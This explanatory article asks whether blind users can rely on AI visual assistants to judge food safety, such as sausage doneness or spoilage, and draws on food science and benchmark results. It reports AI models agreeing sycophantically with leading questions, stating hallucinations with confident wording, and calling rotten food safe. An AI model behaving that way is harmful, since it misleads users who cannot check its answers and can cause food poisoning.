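# Can blind people rely on AI visual assistants for safety judgements, such as whether food is cooked?

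## What visual assistants do and why blind users ask them about safety

A visual assistant is an app or device that lets a person ask an AI model about a picture or live video and get an answer in speech or text. Many users are blind or have low vision, ranging from no light perception to some usable sight. Most of their questions are mundane, such as what a tin contains, what colour a shirt is or where an earbud fell, but some concern safety. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a diary study of 20 blind and low-vision people, whose questions included "Is my sausage well-cooked?" and others about medicines, dosages and allergens.

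The sausage question is harder than it sounds because doneness can refer to look and texture, such as whether the skin has browned, or to whether the middle got hot enough to kill the bacteria that cause food poisoning. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues list the question as a request for a visual feature, which fits look and texture. Someone about to eat the sausage probably cares at least as much about the bacteria.

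### The tools in late 2026

Be My AI is part of Be My Eyes, an app that began by connecting blind people with sighted volunteers over video. The user takes a photograph, hears a description, and can then ask follow-up questions or add more photographs. Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI* says that OpenAI processes the pictures and questions, that the service does not accept video, and that users should not rely on it for medicines or other safety issues. Microsoft's *Seeing AI* is a free app that reads text, describes photographs and identifies products. Microsoft's *Seeing AI app launches on Android* also lists narrower functions, including a colour identifier and a tone that tracks the brightness of the surroundings.

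General-purpose chatbots do much the same job. OpenAI's ChatGPT has accepted photographs since 2023. Users of Google's Gemini Live, the spoken version of the Gemini assistant, can share their phone's camera during a conversation. On 1 October 2026 Google added Guided Vision, a mode for blind and low-vision users that describes the surroundings as the camera moves. If the view is poor, it prompts the user to pan right, tilt down or step back, according to *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026).

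Smart glasses put the camera in the frame and leave both hands free, which matters at a stove. Their use is growing. Moon (2026) reported in *Meta is giving away 15,000 AI glasses* that Meta is donating the pairs to an Irish sight-loss charity. Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz (2026) reported in *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur’s AI app helps others ‘see’ the world* that ScribeMe, an app that runs on phones and on Meta's glasses, has thousands of users across 140 countries. Whether a person or an AI answers through the glasses depends on the app. Be My Eyes on Meta's glasses offers calls to volunteers and company help desks, but Be My AI does not yet run on wearable devices, so a blind cook who opens Be My Eyes through the glasses reaches a person.

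In remote sighted assistance, a human volunteer or paid agent looks through the user's camera and answers questions. Be My Eyes has more than 8 million volunteers for over 750,000 users, according to Be My Eyes' *The app that describes the world for you*. Aira employs professional interpreters, who see the user's live video and location. Aira has also developed AI with Google DeepMind. In an early pilot, a human agent silently sat in on the sessions, according to the Braille Monitor (2025), a magazine of the US National Federation of the Blind. The company still employs a few hundred human agents. Its chief executive, Troy Otillio, told Semafor that some tasks remain too hard for AI, such as counting the stairs left in a staircase.

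There are ten volunteers for every user, so a shortage of helpers can't be the whole reason people ask an AI whether a sausage is cooked. Privacy is part of the reason, since a volunteer sees the user's kitchen, post and pill bottles. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues list privacy and training among the weaknesses of human help. They also describe how barriers to cooking and managing medicines at home undermine blind people's independence. An AI answer is available at any hour, is free on several of these apps, and doesn't require asking a stranger or repeatedly asking a spouse. A remote volunteer can ask the cook to roll the sausage over or cut it, and can admit to being unsure, but sees only what the camera shows.

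### How a vision-language model produces an answer

The AI tools use vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text or speech. Companies publish little about how their current models work, but the common design is as follows.

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that give the colour of each point. Software divides the grid into small squares, and a neural network called the image encoder turns each square into a long list of numbers that represents its edges, textures, shades and likely contents. Some detail is lost at this stage, and if the software shrinks the photograph first, a thin line of pink at the end of a sausage may disappear.

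The model also turns the words of the question into lists of numbers, and it processes the picture and words together as one sequence. This sequence usually includes earlier parts of the conversation. The app that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built sent the photograph and the entire chat history to OpenAI's GPT-4o with every new question. A mistake in the first description therefore stays in the input, and later answers can build on it.

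From this sequence the model calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again until the reply is complete. In symbols, for a reply made of the pieces $w_1, w_2, w_3$ and so on:

$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{picture, question}) = P(w_1 \mid \text{picture, question}) \times P(w_2 \mid \text{picture, question}, w_1) \times \dots$$

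A listener never notices this, since Be My AI delivers the text only when it is complete. But the order matters, because if the first piece is "Yes", everything after it continues from that "Yes".

The probabilities come from training. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the first model behind Be My AI, describes how OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next word in a large collection of text and images, then adjusted it towards replies that human trainers preferred. A model trained this way learns a lot about how people caption pictures of sausages. It also acquires a language prior, which is a tendency to give the answer that is common in text, whatever the picture shows.

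A simplified calculation shows how the prior can take over. Treat the model as if it weighed evidence by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{picture, question})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{picture, question})} = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{question})} \times \frac{P(\text{picture} \mid \text{yes, question})}{P(\text{picture} \mid \text{no, question})}$$

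Suppose, with invented numbers, that "yes" is four times as likely as "no" based only on the words of a question about whether dinner is cooked. A sharp photograph of a plainly raw sausage might be a hundred times more probable if the right answer is "no". That lowers the odds of "yes" from 4 to 0.04, and the model answers correctly. A dim photograph that would look much the same either way leaves the odds at about 4 to 1, so the cook will most likely hear "yes" even though the picture contributed almost nothing. Real models don't do this calculation explicitly, but it shows why a poor picture can yield a definite answer.

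The assistant also uses the wording of the question to produce its reply, so asking "It's done now, isn't it?" may make a "yes" even more likely. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with what the user suggests or seems to want, despite the evidence.

None of this shows in the wording of the answer. A model can generate "Yes, the sausage is nicely browned and fully cooked" as easily as a hedged sentence, and the app does not read the probabilities aloud. Even if it did, they would measure how expected each word was, which is only loosely related to the chance that the sausage is safe. In 2023, early testers of Be My AI complained of basic errors delivered with what OpenAI called "misleading matter-of-fact confidence"; one was told about a menu item that did not exist. In the diary study, late in 2024, GPT-4o still gave confident-sounding answers about text it could not read.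 Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that the preference stage of training causes this, because people tend to mark down replies like "I am unsure". That is plausible, but their study did not test it.

Asking the same question again is a weak way to check an assistant's answer. A changed answer is a useful warning, since medical experts who tested GPT-4V for OpenAI sometimes got both a right and a wrong interpretation for the same question about a scan. Getting the same answer twice is much less informative, because both answers rely on the same photograph and the same expectations the model learned from text.

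### What a camera leaves out

A phone camera records visible light from the surfaces facing it, but not temperature or smell. A photo of sausages in a pan shows one side of each sausage and none of the middle, and sausages at the edge of the pan may be out of frame. Cutting one open helps somewhat, but it exposes only one cross-section of that sausage.

Researchers call a question unanswerable when the picture does not hold enough information to answer it. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a cat, which shows whether the cat is awake but not what emotion it feels. Sometimes the information is missing because the photograph is blurred, too close or badly aimed, and a better one would supply it. Be My AI asks for another picture in such cases, and Guided Vision talks the user through moving the camera. Other safety questions cannot be answered from any photograph.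 Even a perfectly centred picture of a sausage does not show its internal temperature, and the improved picture may make an unfounded answer sound better supported.

### The possible outcomes of a safety question

A reply to the sausage question can be a correct answer, a false safe answer (the model calls unsafe food safe), a false alarm (the model calls safe food unsafe), an abstention (the model answers that it cannot tell), or an irrelevant answer.

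| What the cook hears | The sausage is safe | The sausage is not safe |
|---|---|---|
| It is cooked | Correct | False safe answer |
| It needs longer | False alarm | Correct |
| The photograph does not show enough to tell | Abstention | Abstention |
| There are two sausages in a black pan | Irrelevant answer | Irrelevant answer |

An assistant that wrongly describes food as safe can put someone in hospital. One participant in the diary study, a man with low vision, asked GPT-4o whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The reply was no, but a friend nearby confirmed that there was mould. A false alarm usually results in a dry sausage or some wasted food, although a long run of them will probably teach the cook to ignore warnings. If the assistant declines to answer, the cook knows as much as before.

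Irrelevant answers may be more harmful than they look. Mirchandani's *AI can describe a picture* (2026) reports a University of Maryland study which found that Be My AI often gives long descriptions instead of the specific information a user needs. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), based on interviews with 14 Be My AI users, similarly found that the system often failed to identify what the user was trying to do. A cook who asks whether sausages are cooked and hears about "browned sausages with crisp edges" could easily assume that they are.

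A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between false alarms, false safe answers and abstentions. Suppose an assistant judges 100 photographs of sausages, 80 of them safe and 20 undercooked. If it makes ten mistakes, it is 90% accurate whether they are all false alarms or all false safe answers, but it passes no undercooked sausages in the first case and half of them in the second. A program that always answers "cooked" gets 80%. An assistant that abstains on 40 photographs and is right about the other 60 passes no undercooked sausages, but it gets only 60% if abstentions count as failures.

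An accuracy score is of little use for safety unless the study also reports what share of the dangerous cases the assistant called safe. Many studies don't report this, often because they set out to measure something else. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues graded replies more finely than most, with separate categories for partly correct answers, abstentions and ignored questions. But their scale would still count both calling a raw sausage cooked and calling a cooked sausage raw as "incorrect".

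### Why not being able to see changes the risk

A sighted person who tries the same app on the same sausage automatically checks the answer by looking. If the app replies "fully cooked" and the sausage is grey and glistening, the error is obvious. They can also see whether the photograph is blurred or shows the wrong pan. Someone with no usable sight can't make either check, and a hallucination, a statement that nothing in the picture supports, sounds the same to them as a true description. People with low vision may be able to make some of these checks, depending on what they can see.

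To catch an assistant's error, a blind user needs another sense, a tool or another person. A blind cook can smell and listen to the pan, feel the firmness of the meat with a fork, use a timer or a talking thermometer, or ask a neighbour. Each of these checks takes more time and effort than a sighted person's glance, and the cook has to decide to make that effort before knowing whether anything is wrong.

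Users find out about some errors without having to check. When the assistant in the diary study misread an aeroplane seat number, the passenger discovered the mistake during boarding and gave the exchange the lowest satisfaction score. Users are less likely to notice when an assistant wrongly says a sausage is cooked. Food poisoning can take hours or days to appear, many people who eat undercooked meat don't fall ill, and those who do may blame a different meal. This matters when interpreting users' reports of trust, because low ratings in the diary study mostly followed errors that participants had noticed. An unnoticed error could well have received the top score.

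The gap between blind and sighted users is wide for visible mould, a raw surface or the wrong packet, which a sighted person can identify by looking. It is much narrower for the temperature at the centre of a sausage, which a sighted cook can't see either.

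## Food science: what a photograph can show about cooked or spoiled food

The middle of a pork or beef sausage should reach 71°C, according to *Cook to a Safe Minimum Internal Temperature*, the US government's chart for home cooks. The table below draws on that chart and on *Is it done yet?*, a card from the Food and Nutrition Service of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) that warns cooks they can't tell whether food is done just by looking.

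| Food | Temperature the centre should reach |
|---|---|
| Steaks, chops and roasts of beef, pork, veal or lamb | 63°C, then a 3-minute rest |
| Fish | 63°C |
| Minced beef or pork, including sausages | 71°C |
| Chicken, turkey and duck, whole, in pieces or minced | 74°C |
| Casseroles and reheated leftovers | 74°C |

Sausages need more heat than steaks because they can have bacteria inside. On a whole cut of red meat, bacteria stay on the outside, where the pan kills them early in cooking. Mincing can spread them through the meat, as King and Whyte explain in *Does It Look Cooked?* (2006), a review of research on the colour of cooked meat.

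The World Health Organization advises cooking food in general to 70°C, while the European Food Information Council suggests 72°C for at least two minutes. In *Cooking chicken at home*, Langsrud, Sørheim and colleagues (2020) attribute such differences to different safety goals and varying data on how many bacteria raw meat carries and how fast they die.

Heat kills bacteria gradually, so time matters as well as temperature. Microbiologists use the D-value, which is the time it takes to kill nine-tenths of the bacteria at a given temperature. For *Salmonella* in chicken, *Review of Quantitative Microbial Risk Assessment in Poultry Meat* gives a D-value of about 6 seconds at 70°C and 24 minutes at 55°C. Every 6.26°C changes it tenfold:

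$$D(T) = 6 \text{ seconds} \times 10^{(70 - T)/6.26}$$

Langsrud and colleagues' target for safe cooking is a 100,000-fold reduction, or five D-values. By this formula, that takes about 30 seconds at 70°C, 3 minutes at 65°C, 20 minutes at 60°C and 2 hours at 55°C. A chicken fillet that has only just reached 60°C may still carry plenty of live *Salmonella*, but in a photograph it could look much the same as one that has stayed at 60°C for half an hour and is probably safe.

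The time needed at a given temperature counts only from when the centre of the meat reaches it, which takes longer in a thick piece. *Microbial Food Safety of Sous Vide Cooking Processes of Chicken and Eggs* (2024) cites a test of chicken for *Campylobacter*, a main cause of food poisoning from chicken. After 30 minutes of cooking, the meat had lost only about 75% of the bacteria at 60°C and 90% at 65°C. After an hour, none was detectable at either temperature.

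### Why the colour of meat misleads

Red meat gets its colour mostly from myoglobin, a protein in muscle that binds oxygen. Without oxygen, as in the middle of a pack of mince, myoglobin is purplish red. It turns bright red when oxygen attaches to its iron atom. During long storage the iron loses an electron and the pigment turns brown, so meat can be brown while it is still raw.

Cooking makes myoglobin unfold, and most of the unfolded pigment turns brown or grey. According to King and Whyte, the unfolding starts between 55 and 65°C and is mostly complete by 75 or 80°C. That range includes the 71°C target, but colour doesn't reliably show whether meat has reached it, because the brown form of myoglobin unfolds fastest and the purplish form slowest. King and Whyte describe an experiment in which burgers made from well-oxygenated beef were already brown inside at 55°C, while those made from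 oxygen-starved beef still looked raw.

Salt also speeds up the change. In minced beef with 1.5 to 3% salt, the pigment broke down almost twice as fast as in unsalted beef. Sausages contain salt, so they may well brown early more often than burgers, although these experiments used beef and lamb mince, not sausages. Nitrite, which is used to cure some sausages, instead fixes a red colour that survives cooking.

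*Premature Browning of Cooked Ground Beef* (1998), a study by USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), measured how often shop-bought ground beef browns too early. Staff bought packs in nine parts of the United States, shaped the meat into burgers and cooked each one to 57, 66, 71 or 79°C. They then cut the burgers in half and compared the colour inside with a printed guide.

At 66°C, 5°C below the target, more than a quarter of the burgers made from fresh meat were already brown or nearly brown. The share rose to as much as two-thirds when the meat had been frozen in bulk and thawed overnight in a fridge, and fell below 15% when it had been frozen as ready-made patties and thawed quickly. Nearly half of all burgers still had some pink at 71°C, as did almost a fifth at 79°C. Temperature explained only about 30% of the variation in colour. FSIS warned of many uncertainties in its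 estimates. The packs date from the 1990s, but the chemistry is the same today.

In these figures, about half the burgers had lost all their pink at 71°C, compared with perhaps a quarter at 66°C. A brown centre therefore roughly doubles the odds that a burger reached 71°C rather than just 66°C. If a cook thought the two temperatures equally likely beforehand, a burger that looked brown would still have about a one-in-three chance of being undercooked. Brown is better evidence against serious undercooking, since at most 7.5% of burgers looked brown or nearly brown at 57°C. For meat frozen in bulk, a brown centre may be almost no evidence of how well it was cooked.

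Until June 1997, FSIS told people to cook burgers until the centre and juices were no longer pink, according to its *Color of Cooked Ground Beef as It Relates to Doneness*. Langsrud and colleagues quote similar advice from after the change, in which the European Food Information Council tells cooks without a thermometer to look for clear juices and no pink meat. A vision-language model has probably learned this rule from cookery text, and could apply it perfectly and still judge an undercooked burger safe.

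Low acidity is the main reason meat stays pink after it is safe to eat. Myoglobin, the pigment that makes meat red, unfolds more slowly in less acidic meat, which often comes from animals that were stressed for a long time before slaughter. King and Whyte cite a survey in which 36% of 295 raw US beef samples were less acidic than normal. Steaks packaged with a little carbon monoxide were also still visibly red inside at 79°C. Even well-done turkey can turn pink when gases in a hot oven react with its pigments, according to FSIS's *Is Pink Turkey Meat Safe?* (2010).

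This kind of mistake usually leads to nothing worse than dry meat. But King and Whyte warn that people who see pink meat at a safe temperature may start to doubt their thermometer and stop using it. An assistant that keeps reporting "pink, undercooked" could have the same effect on a blind cook.

### How well people judge doneness from photographs

Some of these problems would remain for any observer with any camera. A photograph of the outside of a burger can show whether it is raw or cooked, but hardly whether it is slightly or well cooked. In *A Comparison Study of Quality Attributes of Ground Beef and Veal Patties*, redness on a standard scale fell from about 35 in raw beef patties to between 11.9 and 13.5 after cooking, whether the patties had reached 55°C or 76°C.

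Cutting the meat open helps, but the timing of the picture matters. Scientists at the USDA Agricultural Research Service found that burgers keep browning after they leave the grill. One cooked to 57°C and left for about four minutes looked the same as one cooked to 71°C. By contrast, Prill, Drey and colleagues, in *Do Published Cooking Temperatures Correspond with Consumer and Chef Perceptions...* (2019), measured the cut faces of 360 steaks for 12 minutes and found that those cooked to medium or less became redder in the air.

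Prill and colleagues also asked 1,134 consumers to name the doneness of steaks from photographs. Conditions were nearly ideal, with every steak cut open and photographed immediately, from the same distance, against black and under the same lights. Consumers chose the grade that matched the cooking temperature only 27 to 35% of the time, and for each grade, 16 to 36% of them were off by at least two grades. Over a third judged steaks cooked to only 54°C to be at least medium-rare. Some of this is disagreement about what words like "rare" and "medium-rare" mean, and 83 chefs who took the same test also tended to differ from the official scale by a grade. But that disagreement is also a problem for anyone who relies on a verdict like "medium" from a person or a model.

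Photographs don't seem to be the main difficulty. Prill and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated real steaks and photographs of them much the same. But lighting can make food look more cooked than it is. In *Changes in Lighting Conditions May Negatively Impact Perception of Doneness*, Chambers, Godwin and Maughan (2016) showed 104 people photographs of turkey patties under five kinds of lamp. Under soft white LED and halogen light, more people judged undercooked patties to be done. For an AI model, the lighting that matters is the kitchen's when the photograph is taken, and a blind cook may have no reason to turn the light on.

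A machine might detect small colour differences that people miss. King and Whyte describe burgers cooked to 66°C and 71°C that looked identical to people but that a colour-measuring instrument could tell apart. However, such an instrument uses its own controlled light, while a phone works with whatever light there is and adjusts the colours automatically. FSIS also used an instrument, which detected the same effects of freezing and thawing as the human observers did. The misleading colour is in the meat itself, so a more sensitive camera would still record it.

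### How households judge chicken, and which bacteria survive

Chicken breast contains little myoglobin, so it offers even less colour to judge by. Langsrud and colleagues visited 75 households in France, Norway, Portugal, Romania and the UK and filmed people cooking chicken as they normally would. Most used more than one method to decide when it was ready. Forty households judged the time from experience, 34 looked at the outside, 33 looked at the colour inside and 30 felt the texture with a utensil or their fingers. Five relied on sound or smell, and one used a thermometer. In a survey of 3,969 households in the same countries, half checked the colour inside and 7% used a thermometer.

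The team then tested these methods in a laboratory kitchen. They injected chicken breasts with about two million *Salmonella* or *Campylobacter* per gram and fried them until the centre reached 50, 55, 60, 65 or 70°C. They took samples within 20 seconds and counted the surviving bacteria. They cooked other fillets without added bacteria to measure colour and texture.

Most of the colour change happened before the centre reached 55°C. Redness did not differ significantly between any of the temperatures, and the juices were too pale for the instrument to measure. The force needed to cut the meat was also similar at 55 and 70°C, so most cooks probably can't tell whether it is safe by poking it. At 65°C, well after the meat had turned white, about one in 100 *Salmonella* and fewer than one in 10,000 *Campylobacter* in the centre were still alive. At 70°C the team found neither in the centre.

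One visible sign, the texture of the cut meat, did follow temperature to some extent. The meat looked dense and glossy at 55 to 60°C and had developed coarse fibres by 65 to 70°C. Langsrud and colleagues suggest checking the thickest part for fibres as well as a pale colour. A sharp close-up might show the fibres, but they begin to appear at about 65°C, when many *Salmonella* can still survive. The team called for more research on whether the method is safe.

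Bacteria also survived on the outside of the fillets where the meat had not touched the pan, even when the centre had reached 70°C. This matters because most of the bacteria on an ordinary chicken fillet are on the surface. Some of the surfaces where they survived looked pink and glossy, so a photograph of the sides could reveal undercooking that a thermometer in the middle would miss. Langsrud and colleagues recommend frying every side or finishing the chicken in a sauce.

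The experiment was a severe test. The dose of *Salmonella* was far higher than in most shop-bought chicken, one of the five strains was unusually resistant to heat, and the meat was sampled immediately, without the resting time in which more bacteria would have died. The experiment shows that white chicken can be unsafe, but not how often home-cooked white chicken makes people ill.

Later work is consistent with the findings but doesn't settle that question. *Risk factor analysis of Campylobacter spp., Listeria monocytogenes and Salmonella spp.* (2026) reports *Salmonella* in 12 of 180 samples of chicken that consumers had cooked, and in 15 of 242 from restaurants. Undercooking could explain this, but so could contamination from a dirty knife or plate after cooking. Habits don't seem to have changed much either. In *Self-Reported Food Handling Behaviors of U.S. Consumers While Grilling Poultry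 and Meat* (2025), only about a fifth of respondents had used a thermometer the last time they grilled.

Some products look cooked before they reach the kitchen. Frozen breaded stuffed chicken often has a golden crust because the factory heats it just enough to set the coating, leaving the chicken inside raw. *Thermal Inactivation of Salmonella in Not‐Ready‐to‐Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2025) links such products to at least 11 US outbreaks and about 200 illnesses since 1998. An assistant could easily misidentify this chicken as cooked from a photograph of the crust alone, but a photograph of the packet might lead to the right answer.

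Whole cuts of red meat are the main exception. Michigan State University's *Cook hamburger to 160 Degrees* accepts colour as a guide for steaks and chops, unless someone has tenderised them with blades, which can push bacteria inside. A photograph can be useful evidence here because the surface most needs to be hot, but the cook would have to photograph every side.

### Spoiled food and contaminated food

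A camera is much better at detecting spoilage than contamination with dangerous bacteria. The organisms that spoil food often change it visibly, with fuzzy growth on bread or slime on ham, but those that cause food poisoning often don't. FSIS warns that people can't see, smell or taste the harmful bacteria in food. European monitoring from 2017, cited by Langsrud and colleagues, found *Campylobacter* in 37.5% of chicken samples and *Salmonella* in 4.9%, and a photograph would not have shown which samples were contaminated.

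Mould is often easy to see once it has grown. If a clear photograph shows green fur on a slice of bread, the bread is spoiled, but if it shows none, there may still be mould on the underside, between the slices or in patches too small for the camera to pick up. Blue veins are normal in Stilton but a sign of spoilage in cheddar. A friend could see the mould that GPT-4o missed in the diary study, so a photograph could have shown it.

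Raw meat is harder to judge because its colour depends heavily on oxygen. Mince that is brownish in the middle of the pack may just have had no contact with air. Carbon monoxide in the packaging keeps meat cherry red, so a red colour is weak evidence that the meat is fresh. A photograph also cannot show how long a dish of rice stood on the counter before going in the fridge.

### Which kitchen questions a picture can settle

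The table below assumes a sharp, well-lit picture of the right thing and an observer who reads it correctly.

| What a good picture can do | Example | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the question | Is the toast burnt? Have these mussels opened? | The answer is itself something visible |
| Settle it in one direction only | Is this bread mouldy? | Visible mould proves spoilage, but a clean-looking slice proves nothing |
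| Not settle it | Is the centre of the chicken hot enough? Does this leftover rice contain harmful bacteria? | The same appearance is compatible with safe and unsafe food |

A photograph can show more about whether seafood is cooked than about whether meat is. The Virginia Department of Health's *Cook to a Safe Minimum Internal Temperature* (2023) gives opaque, pearly or white flesh as the sign that prawns and scallops are done, and open shells as the sign for clams, oysters and mussels. For fish, it allows either an internal temperature of 63°C or flesh that is no longer translucent and separates easily with a fork. A photograph can show whether the flesh is still translucent, and the cook can check by touch whether it separates.

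A photograph can show that chicken is undercooked, as it can show that bread is mouldy. If the cut flesh is translucent and glossy, the chicken needs more cooking, but white flesh doesn't show that it is safe to eat. Pink in a burger is weaker evidence of undercooking, since nearly half of the burgers FSIS tested were still partly pink at the safe temperature of 71°C. Without a temperature reading, it is still sensible to cook a pink burger for longer, because the worst likely result is that it will be dry.

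A photograph of a sausage can show whether the visible side has browned and, if the sausage is cut open and plainly raw, that it needs longer, but not whether the middle reached 71°C. A photograph of a thermometer's display would help because the assistant would only have to read a number, though the cook would still have to make sure the probe's tip was in the middle of the sausage.

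## Tests that ask models safety questions about fixed images

Visible spoilage is one of the few food dangers a photograph can show. In *Visual Language Model-based Food Safety Support for Persons with Blindness*, Hansen, Setia and colleagues (2025) tested four AI systems on it by asking "Is this safe to eat?" about hundreds of pictures of food. They reported cases where a system wrongly called food safe separately from other mistakes, which makes the study unusually useful here.

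A test on fixed images gives every system the same pictures, so differences between the answers come from the systems rather than from how the photos were taken. But the pictures may be much better than the blurred or badly framed ones that blind users sometimes take.

Newer models have replaced all four systems. ChatGPT-4 Vision, from 2023, was the first version of OpenAI's chatbot to accept photographs. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a small, fast Google model from 2024. LLaVA-OneVision, also from 2024, is an open model that anyone can download. VisPercep is a research system for blind and low-vision people.

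*A Multi-Modal Foundation Model to Assist People with Blindness and Low Vision* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how VisPercep works. The Recognize Anything Model first lists the objects in the photograph. VisPercep adds this list to the user's question, along with an instruction to reply clearly and concisely. InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, then generates an answer from the photograph and the expanded question. John-Ross Rizzo is a co-author of both papers, so one of the people who ran the food test had also helped create a system it tested.

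### Fresh and rotten food

The first task used 120 images of six types of food, 60 fresh and 60 rotten. The false alarms in the table below were calculated by subtraction from Hansen and colleagues' figures.

| System | Correct | False safe answers | False alarms | No clear choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisPercep | 105 (88%) | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4 Vision | 101 (84%) | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 101 (84%) | 12 | 3 | 4 |
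| LLaVA-OneVision | 56 (47%) | 16 | 4 | 44 |

VisPercep had the highest accuracy, but it labelled 13 of the 60 rotten items as safe. ChatGPT and Gemini were equally accurate, but ChatGPT labelled one rotten item as safe and Gemini labelled 12.

ChatGPT gave few false safe answers, but on 17 of the 120 images it gave no clear choice, and the user would have had to find out some other way. When it did choose, it was right 101 times out of 103. LLaVA-OneVision failed to choose far more often and was still wrong on 20 of the 76 images where it did choose, so frequent abstention doesn't show that a system's other answers are reliable.

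The samples are small. ChatGPT's one false safe answer in 60 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 9% (95% confidence interval), so its error rate on rotten items may not be close to one in 60. For VisPercep, the interval is about 13% to 34%, so the difference between the two systems is unlikely to be due to chance. The images also covered only six types of food.

The number of false "safe" answers is a little surprising for a system designed for blind people. One possible reason is the instruction that Hao and colleagues describe, which calls for a clear reply and doesn't include "I can't tell" as an option. Another is that a list of objects probably includes the food but not its condition. Hansen and colleagues' figures can't confirm either explanation.

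InstructBLIP also gave a poor answer about rotten fruit in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), which pairs a picture of a mouldy apple with a request that calls the fruit delicious and asks for a slogan. One version of InstructBLIP replied "fresh fruit, can't wait", while GPT-4V, the model behind ChatGPT-4 Vision, declined to help. This is a single picture, and the user asked for a slogan rather than a safety check. But it is a plausible case of sycophancy, and a blind person who has been told that an apple looks delicious might well repeat that in a question.

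### Food photographed as it spoils

Hansen and colleagues' second, harder task used 352 time-lapse images of 16 types of food spoiling. Five people judged when each food stopped being safe to eat, and the cut-off was the majority view.

| System | Correct | False safe answers | False alarms or no clear choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 285 (81%) | 20 | 47 |
| ChatGPT-4 Vision | 250 (71%) | 14 | 88 |
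| VisPercep | 249 (71%) | 96 | 7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 214 (61%) | 127 | 11 |

VisPercep gave almost seven times as many false "safe" answers as ChatGPT, although their totals of correct answers differed by only one. Nearly all of VisPercep's mistakes were of this dangerous kind, while most of ChatGPT's failures were false alarms or unclear replies.

The figures also limit what share of the unsafe images each system could have passed. LLaVA-OneVision wrongly passed 127 images, so at least 127 counted as unsafe. ChatGPT therefore passed at most 11% of the unsafe images and Gemini at most 16%. VisPercep passed at least 27%, which would be its share if all 352 images were unsafe.

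However, these scores measure agreement with five people looking at pictures, which is a weak standard of safety. Nobody can see the bacteria that cause food poisoning, so all five could wrongly judge a dish safe. A three-to-two vote also counts the same as a unanimous one in setting the cut-off.

The position of the cut-off is partly arbitrary too. Valdes, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Food Degradation Analysis Using Multimodal Fuzzy Clustering*, treat decay as a gradual process without rigid boundaries between stages. Calling food safe one picture after the cut-off counts as the same error as calling thoroughly rotten food safe, although the risk is probably quite different.

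People also reject food for reasons other than danger. *Changes in appearance during the spoilage process of fruits and vegetables* describes an online study in which 366 US consumers looked at a banana, a mango, a cucumber and an avocado at five stages of decay. The number willing to eat each one was linearly related to how much of it looked affected. They also found the food less attractive and more disgusting as it decayed. A blackened banana may put people off without being harmful, so some of the systems' answers that were counted as errors could have been right.

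Agreement with sighted people is still worth measuring, because it shows whether a blind person would get roughly the same answer from the assistant as from a sighted friend looking at the same picture.

### How often a "safe" answer is wrong

VisPercep called 13 of 60 rotten items safe, or about 22%. This doesn't mean that 22% of its "safe" answers are wrong, because that also depends on how much of the food people ask about is rotten. If $p$ is the rotten share, then:

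$$\text{share of "safe" answers that are wrong} = \frac{p \times \frac{13}{60}}{p \times \frac{13}{60} + (1-p) \times \frac{58}{60}}$$

The fraction is the number of rotten food items that VisPercep labels safe divided by the number of all items it labels safe, including fresh food, which it recognised 58 times out of 60.

Suppose people ask about 1,000 items, of which 50 are rotten. VisPercep would call about 11 of the rotten items safe (50 × 13/60) and about 918 of the 950 fresh items safe (950 × 58/60). About 1.2% of its 929 "safe" answers would therefore be wrong.

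Now suppose that half of the items are rotten. VisPercep labels about 108 of the 500 rotten items and about 483 of the 500 fresh ones safe. Of these 591 "safe" answers, 108, or about 18%, are wrong. A "safe" answer is now about 15 times more likely to be wrong, even though the system hasn't changed.

The table below shows the same calculation for all four systems. The ranges cover every possible split between fresh and rotten among the images without a clear choice.

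| System | 1 in 20 items rotten | 1 in 5 rotten | 1 in 2 rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 Vision | about 0.1% | 0.4–0.6% | 1.7–2.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.1–1.2% | about 5% | 17–18% |
| VisPercep | 1.2% | 5% | 18% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 1.5–7% | 7–25% | 22–57% |

The right-hand columns are probably closer to real use. People are more likely to ask when the bread is a week old or the fridge smells odd, so the food they photograph is rotten more often than food in general. That makes each "safe" answer less trustworthy.

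Food that someone is unsure about is also likely to be only partly spoiled. The 13-in-60 rate comes from a task that divided food only into fresh and rotten, and VisPercep may do worse on food in between. If so, even 18% is too low. However, "wrong" here means that the food is rotten, not that it will make someone ill.

Warnings, by contrast, are more reliable when rotten food is more common. When half the items are rotten, about 96% of VisPercep's "unsafe" answers are right, because it rarely raises a false alarm. When only 1 in 20 is rotten, that falls to about 55%. A user who already suspects the food therefore has good reason to believe a warning, and doing so wastes some food at worst.

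### Newer models and spoiled food

A test of more recent models includes questions about spoilage, but it doesn't separate false assurances of safety from false alarms. *NoteVQA* (Jiang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 252 questions that people had posted with photographs on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. Of these, 24 concerned spoilage, including 14 about food.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3-Flash did best, each getting 13 of the 24 right. Claude Opus 4.7 got nine right and Qwen3.8-Flash six. The tests are too different to compare these scores with Gemini 1.5 Flash's 84% on fresh and rotten food. The reference answers in *NoteVQA* average more than 100 words and draw on replies from knowledgeable users, so a bare "yes" or "no" would not have been enough. Jiang and colleagues also considered difficulty when cutting down the set, so these questions are probably harder than a routine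 one about mouldy bread.

The spoilage scores are also imprecise, because each question is worth about four percentage points and a vision-language model did the grading. The results show that recent models can fail on questions that real people ask about spoiled things, but no published test appears to have measured whether these models call rotten food safe less often than ChatGPT did in 2023.

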